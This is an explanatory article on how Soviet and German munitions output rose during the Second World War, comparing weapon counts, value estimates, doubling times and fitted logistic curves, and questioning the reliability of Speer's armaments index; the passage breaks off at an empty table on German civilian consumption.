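# Soviet and German armaments production ramps in the Second World War

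## The two ramps and how output is measured

During the Second World War the Soviet Union and Germany each multiplied their weapons output within about three years. A ramp is a steep, sustained rise in a country's rate of munitions production. Munitions include weapons, ammunition, and combat vehicles, ships and aircraft, but not food, fuel or clothing. Most of the figures for comparing the two ramps come from the economic historian Mark Harrison. *The Soviet Defense Industry Complex in World War II* (Harrison 1994) puts the Soviet increase in munitions output at roughly fourfold over 1940, even though the German army overran much of the country's western industry during the ramp. German output more than tripled between early 1942 and July 1944, according to an index compiled at the time by the staff of the armaments minister, Albert Speer.

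The Soviet ramp came earlier and in a much poorer country, which historians have had to work to explain. They also dispute whether Speer caused the German rise at all. Scherner and Streb (2016), in *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II*, find no break in the trend in 1942, the year he took office. More recently, the two cases have become relevant to forecasts of how fast weapons production could rise if AI and robots did most of the planning and factory work, because there are few other ramps of this size to check such forecasts against.

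### From rearmament to the two peaks

Both countries armed for years before they fought each other. *Barbarossa* (Harrison 1992) describes the Soviet build-up as two waves. The first accompanied the First Five-Year Plan of 1928–32, Stalin's crash programme of industrialization, and by its end Soviet weapons output exceeded that of any other European power. The lead faded in the mid-1930s, and a second wave began in 1937. Defence took 8 per cent of Soviet national product that year and 17 per cent in 1940. In Germany, the Four-Year Plan of 1936–40, under Hermann Göring, paid for domestic iron ore, synthetic oil and synthetic rubber to replace imports. Together with aircraft and shipbuilding, these programmes absorbed 70 per cent of German industrial investment in 1937–39. According to figures in *Industrial mobilisation for World War II* (Harrison 2000), the two countries were making munitions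 on a comparable scale by 1940, with the Soviet Union slightly ahead.

Soviet output rose sharply after Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, then fell back. Aircraft factories delivered about 990 machines a month in the first half of the year, 2,200 a month in the third quarter and fewer than 1,100 a month in the fourth. By then many of the big plants were on railway wagons, as Soviet officials moved factories, equipment and people out of the path of the German advance, largely to the Urals and western Siberia. The evacuation had not been planned beforehand. Output climbed again from early 1942. By the last quarter of that year it was within 5 per cent of its wartime peak, and it stayed near that level into 1944.

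The German rise came later. In December 1941, Soviet troops stopped the German army outside Moscow and the United States entered the war, leaving Germany facing a long war against both. Speer became armaments minister in February 1942, after his predecessor, Fritz Todt, died in an accident. His ministry's armaments index set output in January and February 1942 at 100. According to Adam Tooze's history of the Nazi economy, *The Wages of Destruction*, the index reached 230 in February 1944 and peaked at 330 in July.

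The Soviet Union reached its plateau about eighteen months before German output began to peak. The fighting on the eastern front was very evenly balanced from the autumn of 1941 to the summer of 1943, and the Soviet lead in weapons output was widest in 1942. Harrison does not claim that this decided the war, since Germany had other enemies and might have lost anyway.

### Who ran the two war economies

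The Soviet state owned industry and ran each branch through a people's commissariat, or ministry. Before the war, four commissariats, for aircraft, shipbuilding, armament and ammunition, formed the core of the defence industry. The government added two more, for tanks and mortars, soon after the German invasion. Gosplan, the state planning commission, planned output and supplies. The armed forces kept inspectors in all the important defence factories, and these inspectors could refuse faulty weapons, a power that civilian customers did not have.

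From 30 June 1941 the State Defence Committee (GKO), Stalin's war cabinet, stood above all of these bodies. For its first year and a half it worked with very little formal planning. Individual leaders such as Lavrentii Beria, Anastas Mikoyan and Vyacheslav Molotov took on particular tasks with unlimited personal powers, while Gosplan, in Harrison's account, went on coordinating supplies that no longer existed. The government did not bring the allocation of labour under one system until November 1942, and it did not hand day-to-day economic leadership to a new Operations Bureau of the GKO until December. Output was by then close to its peak, so an orderly central plan can hardly have produced the Soviet ramp, though weapons had absolute priority from the first weeks.

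The German army, navy and air force each bought weapons through their own procurement offices, which competed for raw materials and workers. A ministry for armaments and munitions was added in 1940, first under Todt and then under Speer, but it did not control all of these offices. Göring's air ministry had run aircraft production since 1933, and aircraft made up about 40 per cent of German armaments output. Field Marshal Erhard Milch, who headed the air ministry's procurement from November 1941 and had been a candidate for Speer's post, fended off attempts to reduce his responsibility. Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005), in *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II*, date Speer's direct control of aircraft production to March 1944, although he had set the wider framework for Milch's plans before then. For most of the ramp, German armaments output therefore included aircraft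 production that Speer did not directly control. Time magazine's *Hard Nut*, published in late 1943, nevertheless described him as Germany's “overall production czar” as of 2 September.

### Where each country started

The Soviet Union had twice Germany's working population, but nearly all of the difference worked on farms. Harrison sets the two workforces side by side:

| People at work (millions) | Germany, 1939 | Soviet Union, 1940 |
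|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 39.4 | 81.9 |
| Agriculture | 11.2 | 49.3 |
| Industry, construction and transport | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| Large-scale industry alone | 9.8 | 11.6 |
| Artisan industry alone | 5.3 | 2.1 |

About 18.6 million Germans and 20 million Soviet citizens worked in the sectors most important to weapons production. Nobody has directly compared Soviet and German productivity for these years, so Harrison compares each with the United States. Stephen Broadberry found that German manufacturing workers in 1937 produced about as much as British ones, and American workers just over twice as much. Walter Galenson put Soviet industrial output per worker in 1936–39 at 40 per cent of the American level. Together, these estimates imply that a Soviet worker produced roughly 80 per cent as much as a German. Remco Kouwenhoven, however, worked backwards from a comparison for 1987 and put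 Soviet output per worker at only 21 per cent of the American level in 1937 and 10 per cent in 1940, which suggests that a Soviet worker produced at most 40 per cent as much as a German.

A range of 40 to 80 per cent is very wide, and the Soviet figure is the least reliable part of the calculation. Counts of physical goods help a little. In 1940 Soviet crude steel output was 96 per cent of the German, electric power 77 per cent and metal-cutting machine tools 47 per cent. (The heading of Harrison's table reverses the countries, but his text fits only this reading.) Soviet industry thus compared better with German industry in basic materials than in complicated manufactures. On any of these estimates, Soviet industry as a whole produced less than German industry.

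The Soviet Union could not freely move its 49 million farm workers into industry. Farming took up nearly three-fifths of its workforce, yet the country was still worse fed than Germany, which used a quarter of its workforce and some imports. When the Soviet authorities took people off the land during the war, they soon had to send some back. Forced labour does not explain the Soviet lead either. By 1944, some 3.5 million foreign workers and prisoners of war made up a third of the German munitions workforce. The Soviet defence industry took on 853,000 workers in 1942, of whom only 68,000 came from the camps and settlements of the secret police.

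Both countries had slack. Output per worker in German munitions fell by a quarter between 1939 and 1941, and output per hour in Soviet industry as a whole fell by about a fifth. Richard Overy's research, which Harrison accepts, indicates that the German regime restricted consumption and put heavy resources into armaments but did not get the weapons it expected. This contradicts the older explanation that Hitler had chosen to fight short wars with few weapons. Because of the slump, later growth figures depend on the starting year. German munitions output per worker in 1944 was at least 60 per cent above its 1939 level and more than double its 1941 level, but part of that doubling was recovery.

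Harrison concludes that neither resources nor prewar preparation can explain the Soviet lead, and that the cause must be how the two countries managed production during the war. He reaches this conclusion by ruling out other explanations, so his argument is weaker if he has overlooked any.

### Four measures of a ramp

The simplest way to measure armaments output is to count units, such as tanks per month or rifles per year, but the kind of unit being counted can change. Between the third and fourth quarters of 1941, Soviet output of armoured vehicles rose from 660 to 732 a month, even though output of heavy and medium tanks fell from 477 to 384. Light tanks made up the difference. In Germany's last surge, aircraft output by airframe weight doubled between February and July 1944, while the number of aircraft produced per month rose from 1,323 in February to 3,538 by September. Most of these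 were fighters, which weigh far less than bombers. The two periods do not match exactly, but Tooze judges that the count rose faster than the weight.

Adding rifles to tanks requires prices. Statisticians usually value each year's output at the prices of a single year, which removes inflation but makes the total depend on the year chosen. Harrison gives a Soviet example in which a farm worker moves to a gun factory. At prewar prices the country seems richer, because industrial work had the higher value before the war. But the lost food is worth far more than its prewar price in a hungry country at war, and the calculation misses this. Speer's statisticians used 1943 prices for most weapons but measured aircraft by weight.

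Labour per unit, such as the hours needed to build one aircraft, or its inverse, output per worker, comes closest to measuring how well a factory works. It can mislead when a factory moves part of its work to other firms. At ATG, an aircraft firm in Leipzig, productivity rose strongly in 1943. Budraß and colleagues suspect that this was mainly because production of engine mountings had moved to the carmaker Opel and that of tail units to a metalware company. The rise therefore doesn't prove that ATG's own workers had become better at the same job.

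A fourth measure is the share of national income spent on defence, which shows the burden of a ramp but is a poor guide to its size. On Harrison's 1994 figures, the Soviet share rose about fourfold, from 17 per cent in 1940 to 70 per cent in 1942. But the economy shrank by at least two-fifths over the same period. If national income fell from 100 to 60, defence spending rose from 17 to 42, or to about two and a half times its 1940 level. The share rose more than spending did because the rest of the economy collapsed.

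### Production runs, standardization and learning

A production run is all the units of one model that one factory builds without a change of product. The Il-2, a Soviet ground-attack aircraft, was built mainly in three factories, so it had three main runs. Standardization means building few models, with interchangeable parts and few design changes. It makes long runs possible, but runs will still be short if a government spreads one model across many small plants.

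Long runs matter because of the learning curve, the fall in labour or cost per unit as the total number built so far rises. In its usual form, each doubling of that total cuts the labour per unit by the same percentage. Suppose the cut is 20 per cent and the hundredth aircraft takes 10,000 hours. The two-hundredth then takes 8,000 and the four-hundredth 6,400. The savings per aircraft shrink as the run goes on, and switching to a new model loses much of what has been gained. Wolfram von Richthofen, an air force engineer, found the pattern in German aircraft firms as early as 1929, and the air ministry used it to plan production from 1933. The learning curve also makes it harder to judge a minister by output, because unit costs fall in a factory far enough into a run whoever holds office, and output can jump in one year because of a decision made three years earlier.

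### Who made the records

Most of the Soviet weapon counts in the 2000 comparison come from files in the former party archive in Moscow. Its German counts for land and air weapons come from the Soviet official history of the war and exclude production in occupied countries. Speer's armaments index includes that production, so the two German series cover different territory. The index was compiled by officials who worked for Speer, whose success it measured, and Budraß and colleagues report that the officials deliberately chose two weak months as its base.

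Much of what outsiders first learned about German industry came from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a wartime body that sent teams into Germany behind the Allied armies to find out what the bombing had done. According to its *Summary Report*, four of its staff were killed, and it could not reach targets in Soviet hands. ibiblio's *United States Strategic Bombing Survey Reports* lists more than 200 numbered reports on Europe, covering everything from whole industries, such as tanks and machine tools, to single plants. But the Survey's interrogators relied heavily on Karl Otto Saur, one of Speer's senior officials, and Tooze finds it inexplicable that they took his story at face value. Speer's memoirs can't be taken at face value either. Soviet planners and engineers also had good reason after the war to celebrate cheap, standardized weapons, because their leaders had declared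 this the lesson of victory.

The audit reports on German armaments firms are better evidence on costs, because the wartime government wanted to know what weapons really cost so that it could stop overpaying. The Deutsche Revisions- und Treuhand AG, a state-owned auditing company, checked the books of firms in which the state had a stake. Its reports give sales, prices, costs and workforce, and sometimes every machine that a firm bought in the year. Budraß and colleagues use these reports for six aircraft producers and company files for a seventh. The seven represented about half of the German aircraft producers, but because they all made aircraft, the results may not hold for tanks or shells.

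During the war, Gosplan officials drew up balances of labour and materials for the whole Soviet economy. Harrison calls these balances incomplete, but economists later used them and other official figures to build national accounts. Party and government bodies recorded the evacuation while they were improvising it. The armies produced the trial reports and the returns of lost tanks and aircraft, which are the only records made by people who had to use the weapons.

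## Weapon counts: what Germany, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States built

The table below shows how many weapons each country produced per year, in thousands. The tank figures include self-propelled guns, which are artillery pieces on tracked chassis. The combat aircraft figures cover bombers, fighters and reconnaissance planes, but not trainers or transports.

| Thousands | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
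|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tanks and self-propelled guns** | | | | | | |
| Germany | 2.2 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 18.3 | 4.4 |
| Soviet Union | 2.8 | 6.6 | 24.7 | 24.0 | 29.0 | 22.6 |
| Britain | 1.4 | 4.8 | 8.6 | 7.5 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| United States | 0.3 | 4.1 | 27.0 | 38.5 | 20.5 | 12.6 |
| **Combat aircraft** | | | | | | |
| Germany | 6.6 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 19.3 | 34.1 | 7.2 |
| Soviet Union | 8.3 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 29.9 | 33.2 | 20.9 |
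| Britain | 8.6 | 13.2 | 17.7 | 21.2 | 22.7 | 9.9 |
| United States | 3.0 | 9.3 | 24.9 | 54.1 | 74.1 | 37.5 |
| **Guns** | | | | | | |
| Germany | 6 | 22 | 41 | 74 | 148 | 27 |
| Soviet Union | 15 | 41 | 128 | 130 | 122 | 77 |
| Britain | 10 | 33 | 106 | 118 | 93 | 28 |
| United States | – | – | 188 | 221 | 103 | 34 |

The German and Soviet rows come from Harrison's 2000 comparison of the two countries. Most of the British and American figures come from Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, which counts only the months in which a country was at war. On that basis, the Soviet figure of 4,800 tanks for 1941 covers only the second half of the year, so comparing it with 1942 overstates the growth. The American figures for 1941 cover only December. The full-year aircraft figures above are sums of the combat types in *Aircraft and Equipment*, part of a statistical digest of the US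 Army Air Forces. These sums agree with Harrison's totals from 1942 onwards.

The early American tank figures come from a weaker source, an enthusiast's web page called *U.S. arms production*. However, its totals for 1942 and 1943 match the US Army's count of tanks delivered, which Crawford and Cook (1952) give in *Procurement* as 25,000 and 29,500. Harrison's figures for those years are higher, probably because the Army's count leaves out self-propelled guns.

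National borders also affect the comparison. The German rows leave out factories in the Czech lands and other occupied territory, so they understate what German forces received. The Soviet rows cover a country whose territory shrank in 1941 and 1942, when the German army occupied areas where about 85 million people had lived before the war.

### The Soviet lead over Germany

In 1942 the Soviet Union built four times as many tanks as Germany, three times as many guns and nearly twice as many combat aircraft. By 1944 Germany had moved slightly ahead in combat aircraft and well ahead in guns, but the Soviet Union still built 1.6 times as many tanks.

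By contrast, *Industry and the Economy*, a draft chapter by the same author (Harrison 2009), puts the Soviet-to-German tank ratio for 1942 at only 1.2. The draft compares supplies to the eastern front, assuming that 90 per cent of German output went there in 1941–43 and two-thirds in 1944. But this adjustment should raise the ratio, because 24,700 divided by 90 per cent of 6,200 is 4.4. Only dividing Soviet output in 1941 by German output in 1942 gives 1.2. The same one-year shift reproduces the draft's tank ratios for 1941, 1943 and 1944, so the draft almost certainly misaligns the two series.

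The mistake matters because the draft compares each weapons ratio with the Soviet-to-German ratio of soldiers, which was 1.5 in 1942. If the tank ratio had been 1.2, Soviet industry would have supplied fewer new tanks per soldier than German industry, but at the actual ratio of 4.4 it supplied about three times as many. The draft's aircraft ratios are also a little too high. For 1942 it gives 2.4, while the combat aircraft counts give 2.1. Its Soviet figure may include trainers or transports.

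Harrison's 1998 and 2000 tables agree to within 2 per cent on Soviet tanks, guns and combat aircraft for 1942–44, but differ widely on submachine guns. For 1942, the 1998 table, which relies on the Soviet official history, gives 1.5 million, while the 2000 table, which uses archival figures, gives 570,000. Tanks, guns and aircraft are therefore a safer basis for comparing Soviet and German output.

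Gun totals are hard to compare across the four countries because their governments defined guns differently. According to Harrison, small-calibre naval and aircraft weapons made up roughly half of the American total. His British figures add up to about 268,000 guns from the outbreak of war to the end of 1943. A 1944 ministerial statement in Hansard's *British war production statistics* gives just over 115,000 guns above 20 mm for the army in the same period. An enthusiast's page, *British arms production*, lists 43,000 artillery pieces for 1942, while Harrison gives 106,000 guns for that year. These figures could all be right, but the table does not show that Britain nearly matched the Soviet Union in field artillery.

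Differing definitions also affect the count of German tanks for 1940, though this is a smaller problem. Harrison's figure of 2,200 includes armoured cars, whereas the History Learning Site, a popular reference site, gives 1,600 tanks. German tank output rose by about 70 per cent in 1941 if measured from Harrison's figure, but more than doubled if measured from the lower one.

### Germany against all its enemies

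In 1944, after a final surge in production, Germany built about as many combat aircraft as the Soviet Union, but Britain and the United States built another 97,000. Together the three Allies built 3.8 combat aircraft for every German one that year, down from 5.5 in 1942.

Because a count treats bombers and fighters alike, it understates American output in particular: American factories delivered over 16,000 heavy and very heavy bombers in 1944. A comparison by value avoids the problem. Raymond Goldsmith, who had headed the economics and planning division of the US War Production Board, published one in 1946. He valued every country's combat munitions at American prices of 1944. Harrison (1988), in *Resource mobilization for World War II*, reprints his estimates:

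| Billions of dollars a year | 1935–39 average | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.4 | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 17 |
| Soviet Union | 1.6 | 5 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 14 | 16 |
| Britain | 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| United States | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 20 | 38 | 42 |
| Japan | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Soviet, British, American and Canadian total, as a multiple of Germany | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.1 |

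Before the war Germany was buying as many munitions as these four future enemies combined. By 1942 they were outproducing it almost five to one. German output doubled over the next two years, but the ratio only fell to about four to one because Allied output was also growing. Some of the Allied weapons went to the war against Japan, but even with Japanese output added to Germany's, the Allied advantage in 1944 was three to one.

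The United States accounted for most of the gap. *McNair Paper Number 50, Chapter 1* (1996), a study of American mobilization, describes US munitions output at its peak as almost equal to that of all other combatants combined. Goldsmith's estimates roughly support this, with American output in 1943 at 85 per cent of the combined output of the other five countries in the table. The Allies also had much larger national incomes than their enemies, although the Soviet Union's was not much larger than Germany's.

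The Soviet lead over Germany is much smaller by value than in tank counts. Goldsmith estimates that Soviet output was 35 per cent above German output in 1942 and slightly below it in 1944. His totals for 1941–44 are 50 billion dollars for the Soviet Union and 45 billion for Germany. He also puts Germany ahead in 1940, whereas Harrison's later estimate puts the Soviet Union slightly ahead. The Soviet government still kept its production figures secret when Goldsmith was working, so his Soviet estimates are his least reliable.

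Comparisons based on tanks and other land weapons also exaggerate the Soviet lead, because they give too much weight to what Soviet industry did best. Germany built 244 submarines in 1942, while Soviet yards completed 19 major warships. The historian O'Brien (2015) argues that, measured by production and technology, the war was far more a contest in the air and at sea than on land. Aircraft took 24.5 per cent of American munitions spending, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter on aircraft manufacture, and an even larger share of German armaments output.

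The difference between Soviet and German munitions output almost disappears when measured per member of the armed forces. By Goldsmith's figures, the Soviet Union produced 1,100 dollars' worth per member in 1942 and Germany 900. In 1944 both produced 1,400 dollars' worth. The American figure was 5,400 dollars in 1942 and 3,700 in 1944, partly because the United States spent heavily on ships and aircraft. These figures do not measure how well the weapons performed in battle.

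### Doubling times

A doubling time is how long output takes to double if it keeps growing at the same rate. If output rises by a factor of *r* in *n* years, the doubling time is *n* × ln 2 ÷ ln *r*. Soviet tank output rose 3.7 times between 1941 and 1942, so it was doubling about every half-year. German combat aircraft output rose 2.9 times between 1942 and 1944, which gives a doubling time of about 1.3 years. The other series vary a good deal:

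| Weapon | Period | Growth factor | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tanks | 1941–42 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| Soviet guns | 1941–42 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Soviet combat aircraft | 1941–42 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| German tanks | 1942–44 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| German guns | 1942–44 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| German combat aircraft | 1942–44 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| British tanks | 1940–42 | 6.1 | 0.8 |
| British combat aircraft | 1940–42 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
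| American tanks, without self-propelled guns | 1940–42 | 76 | 0.3 |
| American combat aircraft | 1940–43 | 18 | 0.7 |

The Soviet Union increased its output of tanks and guns much faster than Germany did, but its output of aircraft hardly faster. A country can raise its output of one weapon very quickly by taking factories and workers from other uses, so a short doubling time for tanks does not mean that all munitions output grew as fast.

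Which country ramped faster depends on the years compared as well as the weapons. Soviet tank output jumped once and then levelled off. Over 1941–43, a period as long as the one used for the German figures, its doubling time was 1.1 years, close to Germany's. Germany also had at least one very fast year before Speer took office. Its gun output rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to 22,000 in 1941, as steeply as Soviet tank output rose a year later.

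Growth factors also mean little without the starting level. American tank output could grow by a factor of 76 in two years because factories had built only 331 tanks in 1940. *McNair Paper 50, Chapter 9* rejects talk of an American production miracle because growth started from a depressed base. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had built nearly 30,000 tanks and more than 40,000 military aircraft between 1930 and 1940. Harrison thinks much of this effort was wasted, since the army lost many of the weapons at once in 1941 or found them unusable. But the effort left behind factories and workers with experience of mass production. A country that arms early will show a smaller wartime multiple than one that starts from almost nothing, even if it ends up with as many weapons.

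Much of Britain's ramp came at the start of the war. *A volume index of the total munitions output of the United Kingdom* (Harrison, 1989) shows total munitions output rising fourfold in the first 18 months, a doubling time of nine months. Combat aircraft output grew more slowly after 1940, partly because Britain was already building more of them that year than either Germany or the Soviet Union.

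The United States began its ramp well before it entered the war. American factories delivered 177 combat aircraft in January 1940 and 1,378 in December 1941, and monthly deliveries peaked at 6,963 in March 1944. Crawford and Cook value all deliveries to the War Department at 1.4 billion dollars in the third quarter of 1941 and 5.5 billion a year later, doubling about every six months. Their figures include food and clothing, but they cover the purchases of the whole army and its air forces, so the growth cannot be due to a single favoured weapon. In 1943 shortages of workers, materials and factory space slowed the expansion, and from the end of that year deliveries stayed at about 9 billion dollars a quarter.

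### Fitting a curve to the whole ramp

The American figures have the shape of a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve in which growth speeds up and then slows towards a ceiling. Harrison fitted such curves to total munitions output, because growth rates depend too heavily on how much a country had already mobilized before the war. He expressed each country's output *y* as a share of its wartime peak and used the formula

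*y* = *k* / (1 + exp(*a* + *bt*))

where *t* is time in years, with zero at the peak. The ceiling is *k*, and *a* shifts the curve earlier or later. The steepness depends on *b*, which is negative for a rising curve.

A country's output takes 4.39/|*b*| years to climb from 10 to 90 per cent of its ceiling. Output is at 10 per cent when exp(*a* + *bt*) equals 9 and at 90 per cent when it equals 1/9, so *a* + *bt* falls by 2 ln 9, or 4.39, between those points.

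| Country | *k* | *a* | *b* | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.08 | −2.31 | −1.80 | 2.4 |
| Britain, First World War | 1.07 | −2.89 | −1.56 | 2.8 |
| Soviet Union | 1.03 | −3.66 | −1.32 | 3.3 |
| Britain, Second World War | 1.08 | −2.55 | −1.01 | 4.4 |
| Germany | 569 | 6.41 | −0.34 | no meaningful value |

Harrison does not think the differences among the first four cases are large. The British curve for the First World War rests on only five annual observations. For the Second World War, he had no British data for the first half of 1940, which was part of the period of fastest growth. British production rose quickly at first and then slowly towards a peak in early 1944, but a symmetrical curve shows this as one slow rise.

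The fitted curve also makes the Soviet ramp look more gradual than it was. It passes half its ceiling in about November 1941, when output was falling because so many factories were being relocated. It puts output in the last quarter of 1942 at 82 per cent of the peak, when the true figure was at least 95 per cent. Soviet industry was also already producing about a quarter of its peak output in 1940, so it did not have to climb all the way from 10 per cent during the war. The figure of 3.3 years is useful for comparing fitted curves, but the wartime rise took only about 18 months.

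The fitted ceiling for Germany is 569 times the country's actual output in July 1944, and the curve reaches half that level only in early 1963. Neither the ceiling nor the position of the curve is statistically significant, which means the data do not determine either one precisely. Within the war years, the fitted curve is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth, with output doubling every two years.

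The formula fails because German output was still rising quickly in the summer of 1944, then fell as Allied bombing and the loss of territory took effect. The other countries' output flattened out near its peak, and the formula needs this flattening to locate the ceiling. Without it, a very high ceiling fits the German data about as well as a moderate one.

Harrison concludes that Germany's industrial mobilization was a comparative failure because its approach to the peak was too gradual. The slow average growth supports this conclusion. However, he had to join two German indices, one up to 1941 and Speer's armaments index from 1942, and a fault in either could change the shape of the curve. The failed fit does not show how much more German industry could have produced, because the ramp ended before any limit became visible in the data.

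## The German armaments index and the supposed miracle of 1942

Speer's armaments index supplied half of the German series to which Harrison could not fit a curve. It is also the main evidence for a German armaments miracle after 1942. Rolf Wagenführ, an economist from a Berlin institute for business-cycle research, compiled the index. He headed the ministry's planning statistics from 1942 to 1945, according to Pfister's university lecture slides, *Die deutsche Wirtschaft im Zweiten Weltkrieg (1939–1945)* (2022). Much of the rise that Wagenführ recorded was real, but his index makes it look steeper than it was and ties it too closely to Speer.

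### How the index worked

For weapons other than aircraft, Wagenführ's staff multiplied the number made each month by the price of that weapon in 1943 and added up the results. They then compared the total with the average for January and February 1942:

*I* = 100 × Σ*pq* / Σ*pq*₀

Here *q* is the number of each weapon made in the month, *q*₀ is the monthly average in the base period and *p* is the 1943 price. For aircraft, the index used the weight of the bombers and fighters built, so one heavy bomber counted as much as several fighters.

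Using late prices probably made growth look slower than early prices would have. Suppose that tank output rises from 10 to 40 a month while the price of a tank falls from 200,000 to 120,000 marks, and that gun output rises from 100 to 150 a month at a steady 10,000 marks each. Total output grows by a factor of 3.2 at the old prices but only 2.9 at the new ones, because the lower tank price gives less weight to tanks, which grew fastest. The index has the same bias if the weapons that Germany built in growing numbers also became cheaper, as usually happens in mass production.

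On this measure, output more than tripled between early 1942 and July 1944. Harrison's counts of tanks, guns and combat aircraft, which exclude occupied countries, show similar growth, but Goldsmith's estimate of output by value only doubled between 1942 and 1944. The results differ partly because Goldsmith compared whole years, whereas the index figure compares two weak months with the best month of the war.

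### What the index left out and what it should not have counted

Budraß and colleagues cite Wagenführ himself for the claim that Speer's officials deliberately chose two weak months as the base. If output in a normal month had been 10 per cent higher than in January and February 1942, an index with a normal base would have peaked at 300 instead of 330. The choice of base doesn't affect comparisons between later months, such as the 43 per cent rise from 230 in February 1944 to 330 in July.

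The index's starting date was more misleading than its base. Speer's statisticians calculated the index only for his time in office, so on a chart that begins in January 1942, growth seems to start when he arrives. Wagenführ's own figures show armaments output already growing significantly between 1938 and 1940.

The index also included goods from occupied countries. In occupied Poland, output for the German armed forces nearly quadrupled between February 1942 and May 1944, growing faster than the index as a whole. Aircraft firms inside Germany also relied on foreign suppliers. In 1942 Arado obtained components and complete aircraft from Denmark, France and the Sudetenland, the border region Germany took from Czechoslovakia in 1938. ATG received wings and steering gear from Prague and Amsterdam.

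The economic historian Jonas Scherner estimates, in figures that Pfister reproduces, that German imports at constant prices doubled between 1939 and 1943, while the share of finished goods in them rose from 4 to 29 per cent. Imports of finished goods therefore grew about fourteenfold, and some 70 per cent of these goods were armaments. Imported arms were as useful to the German army as domestic ones, but they have to be excluded when measuring how far German factories raised their own output.

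Repaired weapons also counted as output. Repairing an aircraft with minor damage takes far less work than building one, and the repair department at Junkers, the largest of the firms that Budraß and colleagues studied, was booming in 1942–43. As the German armed forces grew and fought on more fronts, they had more damaged equipment to send back, so counting repairs probably raised the later figures more than the earlier ones.

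Outright falsification seems to have come late. Tooze told the historian Laurence Rees that until 1944, whenever Speer announced a record for tanks, factories really had built that many. In the autumn of 1944, however, the ministry added weeks to the last months of the year so that its output curves would keep rising. This came after the July peak, so it can't explain the tripling. But it fits how Speer used statistics. He toured the country with slides of rising output that a team of publicists had prepared.

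### Output per worker

Wagenführ also estimated that the armaments workforce grew by only 30 per cent from January 1942 to July 1944, while output tripled. These figures imply a 2.3-fold rise in output per worker, which historians long credited to Speer's rationalization measures. Many of them also assumed that the firms' equipment had hardly changed, in which case the extra output could only have come from better organization.

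But the output figure includes occupied countries, while the worker figure counts only workers within Germany. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10 per cent of output came from abroad in January 1942 and 20 per cent in July 1944. Domestic output would then have risen from 90 to 240, and output per worker 2.1 times instead of 2.3. Wagenführ conceded that his growth figure might be too high for this reason.

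The choice of starting year has a larger effect. In the productivity series that Harrison uses, output per munitions worker stands at 100 in 1939, 75.9 in 1941 and 160 in 1944. Productivity therefore more than doubled between 1941 and 1944, growing by 28 per cent a year, but rose by only 60 per cent between 1939 and 1944, or 10 per cent a year. Of the 84 points gained after 1941, 24 restored productivity to its 1939 level.

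Harrison similarly sees little change in the pace of total output growth in 1942 when output is plotted on a logarithmic scale, where steady growth appears as a straight line. After a relatively stagnant 1941, Speer's reforms at most returned output to its trend of late 1939 to late 1940. This leaves open whether productivity really fell before 1942 and, if it did, why it fell so far.

### Why Allied investigators accepted the figures

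According to *Kriegswirtschaft und Wirtschaftswunder* (Abelshauser 1999), the US air force assembled the Bombing Survey's economists in March 1945, and they met in Bad Nauheim under John Kenneth Galbraith. They had the files that the Reich Statistical Office had moved out of Berlin, including rapid reports on war production that ran almost to the end of the war. Wagenführ, who had compiled the statistics for Speer, interpreted them for the Survey, and Abelshauser counts him as a member of its team.

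The investigators had some good reasons to trust what they found. The reports were detailed, and the weapons counts behind them were mostly accurate. The index also suited their main question, the effect of bombing, because they needed to know how output moved from 1943 to 1945. The low base in 1942 and the absence of earlier years mattered little for that purpose. Milward (1966), in *Die deutsche Kriegswirtschaft 1939-1945*, praises the Survey's work on the last years of the war as unsurpassed in detail but adds that its staff neglected many of the most interesting developments of the early years.

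As late as June 1942, the British Ministry of Economic Warfare believed that Germany had fully mobilized its economy before the war and that its armaments output had peaked in 1941. The later rise therefore shocked the Allies. Speer and his officials attributed it to his ability as the new minister to put idle capacity to use, an explanation that accounted for it neatly.

This explanation soon reached a wider public. The economist Nicholas Kaldor, who had served on the Survey, wrote in 1946 that Speer's administration was "the single great success which the German war economy can record". Another member, Burton Klein, wrote the standard American book on the subject. An American officer took the manuscript of Wagenführ's own account when Allied troops entered Berlin, and it ended up at a small American university. In 1953 the president of Wagenführ's old institute found it listed in a Library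 of Congress catalogue. It appeared the next year as *Die deutsche Industrie im Kriege 1939–1945*, at first without Wagenführ's name as the responsible author (Wagenführ 1954). When the institute reissued it in 1963, the president said that its facts and figures were still unassailable. For decades, much of the evidence on the German ramp came from one statistical office, even when it reached historians through American reports.

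### Was the war economy limited on purpose?

Wagenführ titled his chapter on 1939–41 "peace-like war economy", and Klein and Milward turned this idea into a theory. Milward accepts that Germany had prepared for war. He puts its arms spending in 1938 at 18.4 billion marks, or 22 per cent of a national income of 82 billion, against 7 per cent in Britain. In his view Germany had prepared specifically for Blitzkrieg, or lightning war, which meant using a large stock of finished weapons to win quickly, before opponents with greater capacity for mass production could catch up. It would also spare German civilians the hardships of 1914–18.

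The Bombing Survey had called this "armament in breadth", meaning many weapons ready for use, as opposed to "armament in depth", meaning investment in the factories, machines and raw materials needed to replace those weapons in a long war. Milward's evidence for a lack of depth includes how fast Britain caught up. At the outbreak of war, the two countries were making about the same number of aircraft a month and Britain was making more tanks, though Harrison's counts put Germany ahead in tanks over the whole of 1940. On this theory, the defeat outside Moscow in December 1941 forced Hitler to give up the short-war plan, and output rose because the economy still had large reserves.

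If Germany had been holding back, civilians should have gone on living fairly well until 1942. Overy's figures, which Pfister reproduces, contradict this:

| | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
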